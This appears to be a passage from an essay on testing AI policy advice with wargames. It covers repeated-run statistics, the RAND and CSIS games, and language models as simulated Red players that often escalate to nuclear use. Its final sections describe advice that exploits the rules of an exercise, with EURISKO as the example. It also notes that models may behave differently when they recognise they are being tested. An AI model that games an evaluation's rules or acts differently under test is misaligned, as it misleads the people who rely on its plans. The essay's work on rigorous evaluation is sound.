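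For a leader who starts with no preference, one game that favours the quarantine raises the probability that the quarantine is the better plan from 50% to 62%, which is odds of 0.62 to 0.38, or 1.63 to 1. Each further independent game that agrees multiplies the odds by 1.63. Five unanimous games bring them to 11.6 to 1, a probability of about 92%. If the games split three to two in its favour, the opposing results cancel and the probability is 62%, the same as after one game.

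If all five designers copied the same wrong table for searching ships at night, the last four games only repeat the first, and the probability stays at 62%. A leader rarely knows whether the games share an error. Even a 10% chance that they do means that five unanimous games raise the probability to only 76%, because games with a shared error would also be unanimous.

Repeating a biased game doesn't remove the bias. An essay in War on the Rocks compares the problem to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise weight that is still wrong. The essay is about repeated runs with one AI model, but the warning applies equally to thousands of automated runs and a few dozen human ones.

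### RAND's Baltic games

Between summer 2014 and spring 2015, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the armed forces, ran a series of games simulating a Russian invasion of the Baltic states. It is the best-known recent case of repeated games giving similar results. Shlapak and Johnson report in *Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO’s Eastern Flank* that in every play Russian forces reached the outskirts of the Estonian or Latvian capital, or both, within 36 to 60 hours. The players were RAND analysts and people from the American armed services and a NATO naval headquarters. They moved battalions across a map of 10-kilometre hexagons and used tables to determine combat results.

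Shlapak and Johnson also tested a remedy and concluded that about seven NATO brigades, including three heavy armoured brigades, could prevent such a rapid defeat. They estimated that three armoured brigades and their supporting units would cost roughly $2.7 billion a year.

The agreement between runs probably had more to do with the starting forces than with the players' choices. Russia had 22 battalions, all motorised or armoured, against NATO's 12, and NATO had no main battle tanks in the field. NATO players could choose where to lose but had little chance of holding out. More runs with the same forces would have produced more defeats without making the forces any more realistic.

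In *Fixing NATO Deterrence in the East*, Kofman (2016) criticized those starting assumptions. He argued that Russia wouldn't conquer three countries just to show that NATO was weak, and that if it did invade, it would bring a force several times larger. He said the Russian force in the game was just big enough to take the Baltic states on paper, yet just small enough for several American brigades to deter. He also thought Russia would do better to attack through Belarus to Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and cut off NATO's troops in the Baltics.

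Mueller, Shlapak and colleagues replied in *In Defense of a Wargame* (2016) that Red's players chose their own strategy, and that several teams did something like Kofman's manoeuvre alongside attacks further north. They also disclosed a detail missing from the public report: when they tested the stronger NATO force, they gave Russia 60 to 80% more troops than in the original scenario. Changing two things at once is normally a mistake, but here the extra Russian troops made the stronger NATO force's task harder, so its success is more convincing.

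The two sides were partly arguing about different kinds of variation. Red's route differed between runs, so playing with many Red teams was a good answer to the complaint about the route. But Russia's aim was the same in every run, and its force varied less than Kofman wanted, and repeating the game can't answer those complaints. Mueller and colleagues answered the one about Russia's aim by arguing, from outside the game, that the consequences of an invasion would be so severe that NATO should prepare for it even if it is unlikely.

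Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 provided a rough check on RAND's wargames. *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) summarises discussions among people who had worked on them. The Russian army had supply problems from very early in the war, which raises doubts about whether it could sustain a rapid advance to the Baltic capitals. Its troops were also less well equipped and trained than expected. If the games overrated Russia's army, they did so in every run, so averaging the results couldn't have revealed the error.

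But the war doesn't prove that the games were wrong. Moscow expected Ukrainian resistance to collapse and didn't prepare for a hard fight, whereas the games assumed that Russia would take a war against NATO more seriously. Gentile and colleagues warn against assuming that Russia will make the same mistake again.

Other people can also undo the benefit of repeated runs by reporting only the most extreme result. Regnier, who has written a critical study of the RAND game and its influence, summarises it as suggesting that the Baltic countries could fall under Russian control within 36 hours. That was the fastest result, and it refers to reaching or entering one or both capitals, not to controlling the countries.

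### Getting more from each run

Pairing the runs, so that each Red team faces both plans, usually reduces the number of runs the most. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the quarantine is really 10 points better, an evaluator who uses separate teams for every run needs about 63 runs per plan (126 in all). If the same team's scores against the two plans have a correlation of 0.6, about 25 pairs (50 runs) are enough. In general, pairing multiplies the number of runs needed by one minus the correlation.

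Cancian and colleagues describe the American services' "Futures Wargame", which played the same scenario twice, once with the planned forces and once with an alternative. The design is right for comparing two plans, but with only one pair of runs, nobody can tell whether a difference in outcome came from the forces or from luck.

Control can also use the same dice rolls for both plans. Before the first pair of runs, it draws up a separate list of rolls for each kind of event, such as weather, night searches and insurers' reactions. If the second freighter to attempt a night passage gets a 12 under the quarantine, it gets a 12 under the blockade too. With a single list, an extra roll for a boarding would shift every later roll, and the rolls in the two runs would no longer match. Sharing rolls doesn't help with events that occur under only one plan, such as boardings.

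#### Varying the assumptions

Cancian and colleagues identified 25 uncertain assumptions for the invasion game. Even two possible values for each would give about 33.5 million combinations. Their base case used the most likely value of each assumption. They then changed assumptions in runs called excursions, for example by having Japan join the war on the first day or never. According to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*, three of the 24 runs used the base case and 21 used other assumptions.

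Each scenario was therefore run very few times, and Cancian and colleagues give an example of how that can mislead. Two runs differed in one assumption, the competence of Taiwan's ground forces. In one, the players fired their missiles as fast as they could, and in the other they conserved them. A reader comparing the numbers might conclude that better Taiwanese ground forces change how quickly a side uses its missiles, but the difference came from the players' choices. Cancian and colleagues base their conclusions on judgement across the whole set of runs and don't treat their figures as statistically significant projections.

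An evaluator who wants numbers should first repeat the base case often enough to see how much results vary when only the players and dice change. An excursion matters if it shifts the result by clearly more than this variation. Changing one assumption at a time misses their combined effects. A side might survive losing the use of Japanese bases or having a missile that can't hit moving ships, but not both.

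Statisticians partly make up for a small number of runs by changing several assumptions in a balanced pattern. With three yes-or-no assumptions, an evaluator could play four scenarios, one with all three changed from the base case and three with a single change each. Each assumption is then changed in two runs and unchanged in two, whereas a base case plus three single changes would change it in only one run of four. The drawback is that the effect of one assumption can't be separated from the interaction between the other two.

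The CSIS blockade game spread its runs across a grid of scenarios. Its designers crossed the two escalation ladders and left out combinations in which one side was far too strong for the result to be interesting, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2025). They played 21 runs across the remaining cells and varied some assumptions within cells. The grid covers many possible blockades but gives few runs for any one of them. This is probably the better use of 21 runs for a government that can't predict how far Red will go. If the quarantine beats the blockade in nearly every cell, the leader can choose it without knowing which cell the crisis will end up in.

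#### Deciding when to stop

An evaluator who keeps playing until the preferred plan is ahead will usually get that result eventually. If two plans are equally good, and the evaluator checks for a significant difference after each of five equal batches and stops as soon as one appears, the chance of a false finding rises from 5% to about 14%. The simplest protection is to write down the number of runs beforehand. In August 2022, Military Times' *In think tank’s Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost* reported that the CSIS invasion study would analyse 22 runs, but the published study has 24. Two extra runs do no harm in a study that explores many scenarios, but they could change the result of a comparison between two plans.

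There are also legitimate ways to stop early. Control can play the plans in pairs, ignore pairs in which both succeed or both fail, and stop when one plan has won four more pairs than the other. If the true success rates are 70% for the quarantine and 50% for the blockade, and results within a pair are independent, this rule picks the quarantine about 97% of the time. It takes about 37 runs on average, compared with the 186 in the table's calculation. The rule needs fewer runs because it doesn't test whether the plans differ, so it picks a winner even when they are equal. That matters little to a leader who has to choose one anyway, but a lot to someone who wants to prove that the AI is better. The evaluator can reduce the risk of a false winner by limiting the number of pairs and declaring a tie if the limit is reached.

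### One surprising run

Many wargamers think this arithmetic misses the point of playing. Cancian and colleagues side with the analysts but describe the dispute fairly. Ed McGrady argues that wargames work best for telling stories, not for analysis, while Peter Perla wants games to raise questions that military exercises and mathematical studies then explore. On either view, a run in which Red hides missile parts in grain shipments is more useful than the average of the eleven runs in which nobody thought of it.

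An average failure rate can hide a serious flaw. Suppose one Red team in twelve thinks of the grain ships, and the trick always works. The quarantine then fails in about 8% of games, but a real government would have months to look for weaknesses, and once it found this one it could use it every time. The 8% only measures how often a team thinks of the trick in a day of play, so the useful result is the flaw itself.

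The RAND games produced findings of this kind. In one run, two NATO heavy brigades counterattacked the side of a Russian advance, and Red's players concentrated waves of aircraft against them. The American units had no short-range air defence, and several battalions took heavy losses. One run was enough to show that this could happen, and it gave planners a specific problem to fix.

But surprises can also mislead. In one run of the CSIS invasion game, the Chinese team tried to defend its own coast while invading Taiwan, and lost its whole invasion fleet in a single turn. If Cancian and colleagues had stopped there, they would have concluded that an invasion was hopeless. But they kept playing, and other Chinese strategies did far better, which showed that the result was an outlier.

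Exploration also needs more runs than its supporters tend to admit. If each Red team has a 10% chance of thinking of the grain ships, there is a 72% chance that at least one of twelve teams will, and it takes 22 teams to reach 90%. The teams also have to be new. Cancian and colleagues found that designers who play their own game tend to settle on a few strategies they think are best, while outsiders bring ideas the designers hadn't considered. Most of those ideas fail, but a few improve on the best play so far. Players also exposed uncertainties the designers had missed. After several runs, the designers saw that much depended on whether a particular American missile could hit moving ships. The published evidence was unclear, so they varied that assumption too.

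The same approach works for the quarantine. When a run produces a surprise, control should keep it in the record, finish the planned runs without telling the other teams, and then play a few more pairs in which every Red team knows the trick. If the quarantine still holds because inspectors can search the grain, the surprise has done it little harm. If it fails nearly every time, the evaluator should report that result separately from the average and ask the AI for a plan that deals with grain ships.

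## Language models as simulated players and opponents

A human Red team needs months to play each plan a few dozen times. Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, write in War on the Rocks that AI players can complete hundreds of runs in hours. Simulated players can also fill roles that are hard to recruit for. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* points out that it is difficult to get an American general to spend a day playing a game in Washington, and far harder to get Chinese or Russian citizens with government connections.

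The speed of simulated play only helps if the model playing Red acts roughly as Red's government would. So far, researchers' simulated leaders have nearly always ended up in some kind of nuclear war, and experts found a simulated Russia too calm.

### Putting a model in a player's seat

A language model only takes in and produces text, so a program has to connect it to the game. On each turn, the program sends the model its role, the situation and a request for orders. It then passes the reply to the adjudicator (sometimes another model) and adds the ruling to the text for the next turn. The designer makes four main choices, each of which can change how Red plays.

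The *role description* can be one line or several pages. In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT 4.0 play Russia in an Arctic crisis game. According to Wolfe (2026), in *Playing the Adversary*, the prompt (the written instructions to the model) gave each Russian institution a weight, with Putin's regime the heaviest, and penalised options that risked escalation. If NATO used force, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1. The prompt in effect reflected the designers' own theory of the Russian government. It left out the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and Wolfe suspects that this made the model less aggressive in covert operations than the real Russia.

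*Memory* is also up to the designer, because a model retains nothing between requests unless the program sends it again. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, let older turns fade from the record but kept any turn in which the opponent went far beyond its stated intentions, since people remember betrayals. In the quarantine game, if a summary left out the sailor who died on deck, the players would not hold his death against the other side in later turns.

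The model can choose from a menu or write its orders in free text. Payne offered 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and described them in words without numbers or ranks. A menu makes choices easy to count and compare. With free text, a simulated Red could order missile parts hidden in grain, an option that would be on a menu only if the designer had already thought of it. The CIA (2025) describes one free-text system, Snow Globe, which can respond to any move a player makes. The drawback of free text is that someone has to decide what each written order amounts to.

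Finally, the model can respond as a single player or simulate a team. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had one model write out a discussion among six advisers before stating the team's decision.

### How closely do they resemble people?

Lamparth and colleagues also ran the most direct comparison between language models and human experts. They recruited 214 people with backgrounds in government, the armed forces, intelligence or academia and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the American president in a fictional crisis near the Taiwan Strait, where a US carrier group faced many small Chinese militia boats. In the first move, the team recommended when to fire and how to use a new AI weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and caused casualties among the militia, and the team had to respond to China. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's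 accuracy, the crew's training and whether China wanted to escalate, making eight versions of the game. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then each played 80 games, ten of each version.

Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, meaning without a statistically significant difference. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models were less like the experts. With only 48 human teams, fairly large differences could go undetected, so these counts may overstate the similarity.

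For someone comparing two plans, it matters more whether the model reacts to a change in the situation as people do. The experts' behavior changed with China's posture but did not clearly change with the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed the same pattern, and GPT-3.5 differed only in reacting to the training. Eight matches out of nine is encouraging, but in five of them neither the experts nor the model reacted, and a model that ignored the briefing would match the experts there too.

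The simulated discussions were poor because the advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when strongly prompted to debate. Including a discussion still made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more aggressive, which brought them closer to the experts, but it also made all three models choose more actions than the experts did. The designer's choice of how long the simulated advisers talk therefore partly determines how violent the game will be.

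Lamparth and colleagues also described every player on a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, and neither description made a statistically significant difference. League and Dawson count the ability to specify a player's background as one of the main advantages of AI players. But if an evaluator had used these models to play the quarantine against several kinds of Red government, the different governments would probably have played alike.

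Newer models may follow their roles better, since all three date from 2024 or earlier. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six later models, including ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3, with students at American universities who had played four exercises, on the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and a wildfire in the United States. Each group represented a government or organisation and picked one economic, one security and one political action from lists of three to six. The models' agreement with the students' choices ranged from 25% (Grok) to 54% (Gemini) in the first round, then fell to between 16% and 33% in the second.

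Picking at random from three to six options would match the students' choices 17% to 33% of the time, so the models did about as well as chance in the second round. Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people update their strategies differently as a scenario becomes more complex. A simpler explanation may be that the models had no first-round results to react to. The students heard and discussed those results before choosing again, but the published prompt asks the model to decide for every government, in both rounds, in a single answer.

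The study also compares each model's choice with that of only one group of students, so it doesn't measure how often two groups would agree. If they would agree only half the time, 54% agreement is as close to the students as any player could be expected to get.

### The escalation studies

Much of the worry about AI players goes back to a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes and reuses its design. One model played eight nations at once for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Rivera and colleagues scored each action, from −2 for a step towards peace to 60 for nuclear escalation. They tested five models, all now obsolete, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, from three starting situations, with ten runs of each simulation. All five escalated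 early, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. GPT-4-Base, a version without the usual training on human feedback, escalated most.

Elbaum and Panter, of the Council on Foreign Relations, tested how easily a user could make such a player escalate less. They repeated the neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model that they expected to escalate quickly, and ran each variation ten times. Among other things, they varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words.

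| Change to the simulated players | Average escalation score per nation |
|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.4 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.3 |
| A 50-word summary of research on escalation | 5.9 |
| A request to write private thoughts on balancing goals and risks | 4.6 |
| A request to write private thoughts on de-escalation | 2.8 |

At the default setting, the nations took about six nuclear actions in the ten runs. With the request for thoughts on de-escalation, they took none. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to keep language models out of national security work are premature, but the same result should concern evaluators. Adding fewer than 50 words to the prompt more than halved Red's aggression, which could decide whether the quarantine looks safe. No people played this game, so there is no human play to show which version of Red was realistic. The lowest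 temperature also narrowed the range of scores from about 1–12 to about 1–5, which makes Red more repeatable but probably less likely to surprise anyone.

In Payne's games, the best known of the recent ones, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The program occasionally replaced an action with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only the side that had taken the action knew it was an accident.

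Payne reports the results as percentages. Because each model filled 14 seats, they convert into these counts:

| | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike, or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2, both through accidents |

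No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting line, in about 7% of moves. The other side backed down after only a quarter of nuclear threats.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games between language models. No people played Payne's game, so it has no human baseline, and human rates in other wargames vary widely, from 9% in the second crisis of the International Crisis Wargame to 73% in SIGNAL. The models' rate is much closer to the SIGNAL rate than the two human rates are to each other. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) adds that the scenarios were extreme, often involving a first strike or annihilation, and that Payne didn't use the companies'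 top models.

The most important finding for a test of advice is that GPT-5.2 played differently in games with a deadline. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in one seat out of six and lost all four games against other models. In games with a deadline, it used them in all eight seats and won six games. Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the effects of deadline and scenario, because each deadline came with its own scenario. Even so, a simulated Red may play differently if an evaluator tells it that the game ends on day 60.

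### Why do the models escalate?

Panda and Reddie point to the models' training data. The classic works on nuclear strategy, such as those of Schelling and Herman Kahn, explore threats and resolve, and few authors have written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data. A model trained on this material will have seen many arguments for escalating and few for stopping.

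League and Dawson instead suspect that the game's design leads players to escalate. They had AI players act as two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, though they did stage some nuclear demonstrations. When one country, Red, also received new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. But when League and Dawson gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were launched. They acknowledge that this proves little, because they played only a few runs of each version and because their players, unlike Payne's, had no set goals at first and wrote their moves freely instead of picking from a menu.

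Payne's results suggest that each side is partly right. GPT-5.2 had learned from the same text in every game, yet it went from going nuclear in one of six seats to all eight when the scenarios changed, so training text can't be the whole explanation. But the model matters too, since Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their open-ended games by escalating further under the same rules.

The training-text explanation is also weakened by its use to explain opposite results. Wolfe attributes the simulated Russia's calm partly to training on a broad mass of text, which she says makes models default to rational, consensus-style answers. Solopova and colleagues likewise found that roughly a third of the models' explanations were mainly about stability and de-escalation. According to Panda and Reddie, Payne has suggested that training on human feedback encourages escalation. That may be true of his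 models, but in the 2024 study the model without such training escalated most.

A fairly small experiment, the first on League and Dawson's list, could settle much of this. They would use one fixed version of one model in one scenario, and test every combination of two factors: whether players choose actions from a menu or respond in free text, and whether they choose their own goals or the game sets them. They think a few hundred runs would be enough. If escalation depends mainly on the goals, the earlier studies measured the effects of the games' design rather than the models' own tendencies.

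A language model playing Red could be a very different opponent if its prompt says "land the missiles by day 60" rather than "stay in power". Until someone tests how much this matters, evaluators should treat Red's goal as one of the most important sentences in the prompt. They should test the quarantine against both versions of Red.

### A thousand runs of one model

Running more simulations doesn't correct a bias in the simulated player. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak with a thumb on the scale. Suppose real captains in Red's position would stop for a warship 60% of the time, while the model playing them stops 90% of the time. A thousand simulated runs would put the rate between 88% and 92%, far from the true rate. Twenty-four runs with people might put it at 60%, give or take 20 points, which is less precise but includes the true rate.

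The formula for repeated runs by the same team leads to a similar conclusion. If the model counts as one team and its runs have a correlation of 0.3, 1,000 runs are worth about three independent ones. 200 runs from each of five different models would be worth about 16.

Even that assumes the five models err in different ways. Solopova and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like Cohen's kappa. It was 0.41 among the six models and fell slightly, to 0.39, when they added the students. The models may therefore share some habits that people lack, and using more models won't average those out. An alpha of 0.41 also means the models often disagree, so a result that rests on a single company's model could change with another.

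Some of a model's habits as a player come from historical accounts in its training data. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson describe in their War on the Rocks essay, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the situation on the board, so the model seems to have been repeating history. This makes it hard to check the quarantine game against the Cuban crisis of 1962. Green could discard the answers of people who recognised his disguised conflicts, but a model's training data almost certainly includes detailed accounts of the Cuban crisis, and it may turn Red's ships around because Khrushchev did. As a remedy, League and Dawson propose a study that moves the scenario away from the historical record step by step to see when the model stops following it. In the quarantine game, control might give Red a much stronger navy than the Soviet Union had in the Caribbean. If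 Red still backs down in the same way, the game is testing the model's recall of the crisis.

The company that runs a model can also update it during a test, so that the quarantine is tested against one version of Red and the blockade against another. Evaluators can avoid this by running an open model on their own computers, but this rules out the most advanced models, which may be the ones that leaders consult.

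### Simulated opponents in live games

In the George Mason game, a language model played Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries. The human players had 30 minutes each turn to agree on a joint response to a Russian drilling platform that had anchored near Svalbard, in waters where Norway has exclusive economic rights. A gamemaster checked the model's moves for obvious errors but didn't rewrite them.

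One exchange closely resembles the quarantine. When Norway tried to board and inspect the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged video that made the boarding look like aggression. It also ordered underwater operations that Russia could deny. Some of the attachés then wanted to press on, while others feared losing the public argument. Wolfe takes this as a sign that the model could do a Red team's job of confronting players with specific, difficult choices.

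Wolfe then asked four Russia specialists who hadn't played to review the model's behaviour. They recognised the pattern of ambiguous, deniable pressure but found the model too rational. It never made a nuclear threat, never used personal contacts between leaders to apply pressure, and never overreacted. The prompt penalised escalation, which encouraged caution, and Wolfe notes that nothing in it represented Putin's temperament or a fear of humiliation. The simulated Russian state also worked too smoothly, without supply problems or bad information moving up the chain of command.

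The model made factual mistakes too. It based a "safety zone" on a 1974 convention on safety at sea, but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention doesn't provide for one. It also offered Poland better terms on liquefied gas that Russia doesn't sell to Poland.

This was one game, and it had no human Red team for comparison. The reviewers could judge whether the moves looked Russian but not whether a team of specialists would have played better. In a test of the quarantine, a Red like this would make boarding ships look safer than it is because it never loses its temper, and harder than it is because its navy, diplomats and broadcasters always act together.

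NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger tried a model in several roles and described the results in *From Strategy to Code* (2025). In the first phase, the AI played a whole game by itself. Its story held together, but it made critical mistakes in procedure. In the second phase, with people, it explained the rules well but carried them out badly. In the third, rewriting the rules in a structured format improved its compliance considerably, although the centre gives no figures. A fluent account of a turn is therefore no evidence that the turn was legal, so the evaluator needs a separate check, for example that Red's submarine hasn't sailed further in three days than it could.

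The US Marine Corps is taking a more direct approach with Mindgame, a tournament in which service members play against AI. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) lists the October 2026 announcement, which came before any games and so had no results to report. The tournament can show who wins, but an AI can win by doing things no human opponent would do. For example, a chess program can beat every grandmaster and still be poor at predicting a particular grandmaster's next move.

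Skill does matter, though, because every plan looks better than it is against a weak Red. In *WGSR-Bench*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked about 150 people and several AI models to interpret positions from a Chinese wargaming platform. The people scored 79.9 out of 100 overall, and the best model scored 58.2. On complex situations, the people scored 85.9, and the best model on that part scored 37.5. Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones have probably narrowed the gap, but an evaluator should still check that the model playing Red can interpret positions in the game.

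### What a win against a simulated Red shows

If the quarantine wins 800 of 1,000 runs against a simulated Red, it has beaten one version of one model with one prompt. Panda and Reddie would say that these runs provide data about language models but not about people, and that treating them as a wargame is a "category error". They would rather use models to write scenarios, help players think through an adversary's responses and sort through transcripts afterwards. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, goes further and argues that no wargame involving language models should inform policy without an auditable safety case, meaning a documented argument that others can check. He thinks such games are best used for now to expose failures in AI systems that influence decisions.

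League and Dawson agree that games between models reveal more about models than about people, but they think the games are still worth running because leaders will increasingly decide with AI advice. If the other government also consults a model, that model's habits will affect how the opponent acts. For the quarantine, this argument helps only if the evaluator knows which model Red's government uses and how much its leaders listen to it.

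Matlin's suggestion fits a test of AI advice quite well, because the adviser is itself an AI system that influences decisions. A simulated Red is more useful when it beats the plan than when it loses. If it hides missile parts in grain in 3 runs out of 1,000, experts can judge whether the trick would work without knowing how the model came up with it. The evaluator learns nothing comparable when the plan wins, since Red may have lost because it broke the rules, misread the map or was passive, as GPT-5.2 was in Payne's open-ended games. A sensible division of labour is for simulated players to search for flaws and for people to play the runs that decide between the plans.

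### When the adviser and the opponent are the same model

When a model plays Red against its own advice, it makes the moves it expected when it gave the advice. Payne's games show how this might happen. GPT-5.2 mostly did what it had signalled, and when Claude deliberately went further than it had signalled, GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor judgement by Claude. Payne calls this projection. An adviser that expects its opponent to reason as it does will often be wrong about other governments, but much less often about a copy of itself.

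In Payne's study, games between two copies of the same model also went very differently depending on the model. Claude against Claude reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7, while GPT-5.2 against itself lasted the full 40 turns. Each model played itself only once, and the scenarios weren't all the same. But if the pattern holds, a plan that depends on patience could look excellent when tested with one company's model and disastrous with another's.

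The evaluator can measure this home advantage by having two models each write a plan, then having each model play Red against both plans. The scores below are invented.

| | Model A plays Red | Model B plays Red | People play Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan by model A | 80 | 60 | 55 |
| Plan by model B | 60 | 75 | 58 |

Each plan does best when the model that wrote it plays Red. Plan A leads by 20 points when model A plays Red and trails by 15 when model B does, so a company that tested its adviser only against a copy would report a clear win. The plans score nearly the same against people. Using a different company's model as Red removes part of the advantage, but perhaps not all of it, since there are signs that models behave similarly. The games against people are needed to measure how much remains.

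### Calibrating against human play

Calibration means checking how a simulated player's choices compare with those of people in the same positions. League and Dawson also suggest comparing models with mathematically optimal play and with historical cases. Optimal play shows whether the model is skilled, and history runs into the problem of recitation, so for a test of advice the comparison with people matters most. An evaluator could do it like this:

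1. List the decisions by Red that could reverse the ranking of the plans, such as whether captains stop and whether Red retaliates somewhere else.
2. Have human Red teams play against both plans, and record what they choose at those points and why.
3. Put the model in the same positions many times, with the same briefing and options. Keep the version, prompt and temperature fixed.
4. Compare the model with the people separately for each plan. A model that gives in 20 points too often against both plans may still rank them correctly. If it does so only against the quarantine, it can't.
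5. Work out how often two human teams agree with each other, because no model can be expected to agree with people more often than that.
6. Adjust the prompt using half of the human runs and check it on the other half. Otherwise the evaluator may only have taught the model to repeat twelve particular games.

Cohen argues that even a model that could mirror human decisions wouldn't capture how weird people are. For example, one Red team in twelve might do something that none of the others would consider, and a model could reproduce the typical team perfectly without ever doing anything like it. The evaluator should therefore compare how many different strategies the people and the model came up with, as well as their average choices. A model may also play differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

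If the model does reasonably well, the evaluator can correct its results with the human ones:

*corrected success rate* = *simulated rate in all runs* + (*human rate* − *simulated rate* in the runs that both played)

Suppose the quarantine succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated runs. In the 12 runs that people also play, it succeeds 6 times against the people and 9 times against the model. The correction is 50% − 75%, or −25 points, and adding it to 70% gives a corrected rate of 45%. The corrected rate is more precise than the rate from the 12 human runs alone only if the model and the people tend to get the same result in the same run.

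The number of human runs also limits how well anyone can check the model. If 8 out of 12 human captains stop for the frigates, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 90%. A model whose captains stop 40% of the time and one whose captains stop 90% of the time would both barely pass.

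## Advice that exploits the rules of the exercise

A bad plan can still win when people replace the simulated captains, because the people play by the game's rules, and a plan can win through features of the game that the real situation lacks. This is format exploitation. The player breaks no rule, so it isn't cheating, but it is more than an ordinary error in the rules. If the rules overrate boarding parties, any quarantine gains a little, but a planner that has learned this will put boarding parties into every plan.

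Here is how a quarantine plan could win on the format.

| Route | What Blue does in the game | What would happen at sea |
|---|---|---|
| The rules allow what reality forbids | Each frigate searches ten ships a day, because no rule sets a limit | One search can take a boarding party most of a day |
| The game leaves something out | The frigates stay out for 60 days without refuelling, allies lend their ports, and voters never object | The ships need fuel, and allies and voters have opinions |
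| Moves fit the turn order | Blue boards a freighter and sails away within one three-day turn, before Red can write new orders | The freighter radios for help, and Red reacts within hours |
| Nothing follows the last turn | On day 60, Blue sinks every freighter still at sea | Red retaliates on day 61 |
| The argument pleases the umpire | Blue's orders praise consultation with allies, because the umpire rewards it | The frigates do exactly what they would have done anyway |

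Human players sometimes exploit the rules too. In SIGNAL, players used nuclear weapons only in the last round in roughly one game in ten. A program can search for such loopholes far longer than a person would, and it may not filter out absurd ones.

### EURISKO's fleets

The classic case of advice that exploits the rules comes from Trillion Credit Squadron, a hobby tournament based on the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player spent an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of up to 100 warships. Douglas Lenat, a Stanford computer scientist who had never played the game, entered the 1981 national tournament in San Mateo, California, with a fleet that he and his program EURISKO had designed.

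Lenat explains how the program worked in his 1983 article *EURISKO*. He described the game to it in 146 concepts, such as "armor" and "missile", and gave it a conventional starting fleet of twenty large, fast ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated battles between the new version and the old one, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. Each morning Lenat deleted the rules that looked wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and the program about 40%. According to Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), which draws on an interview with Lenat, the winning 1981 fleet took weeks of experiments and some 10,000 simulated battles.

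The game's designers had built their own mathematical model, which convinced them that the best fleet was about twenty giant ships. Most entrants brought similar fleets. Lenat brought 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and full of small missile launchers. In a typical battle he lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and sank five. The enemy had only 20, so after five exchanges it had none and Lenat still had about 46. Several opponents resigned early, one before firing a shot.

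The fleet won largely because of the rules:

- A hit on the crew cut it to the largest power of ten below its current size, so 82 people became 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, and the ship fought on as if nothing had happened.
- Most ships carried a single laser that was useless in combat. Under the damage rules, it absorbed a hit that would otherwise have fallen on something important.
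- One tiny, unarmed ship was so agile that ordinary weapons could not hit it. If the battle went badly, it could hold the line alone while the other ships withdrew, repaired themselves and came back. Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, who surrendered.
- The organisers restored every winning fleet to full strength before the next round, so losing 50 ships in a victory cost nothing.

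The organisers then changed the rules, banning repairs during battle among other things, which made many of the 1981 designs illegal or useless. EURISKO searched again under the new rules and produced nearly the opposite fleet, in which most ships were very fast and had no armour. Experienced players jeered at it, as they had the year before, but EURISKO won the 1982 tournament too.

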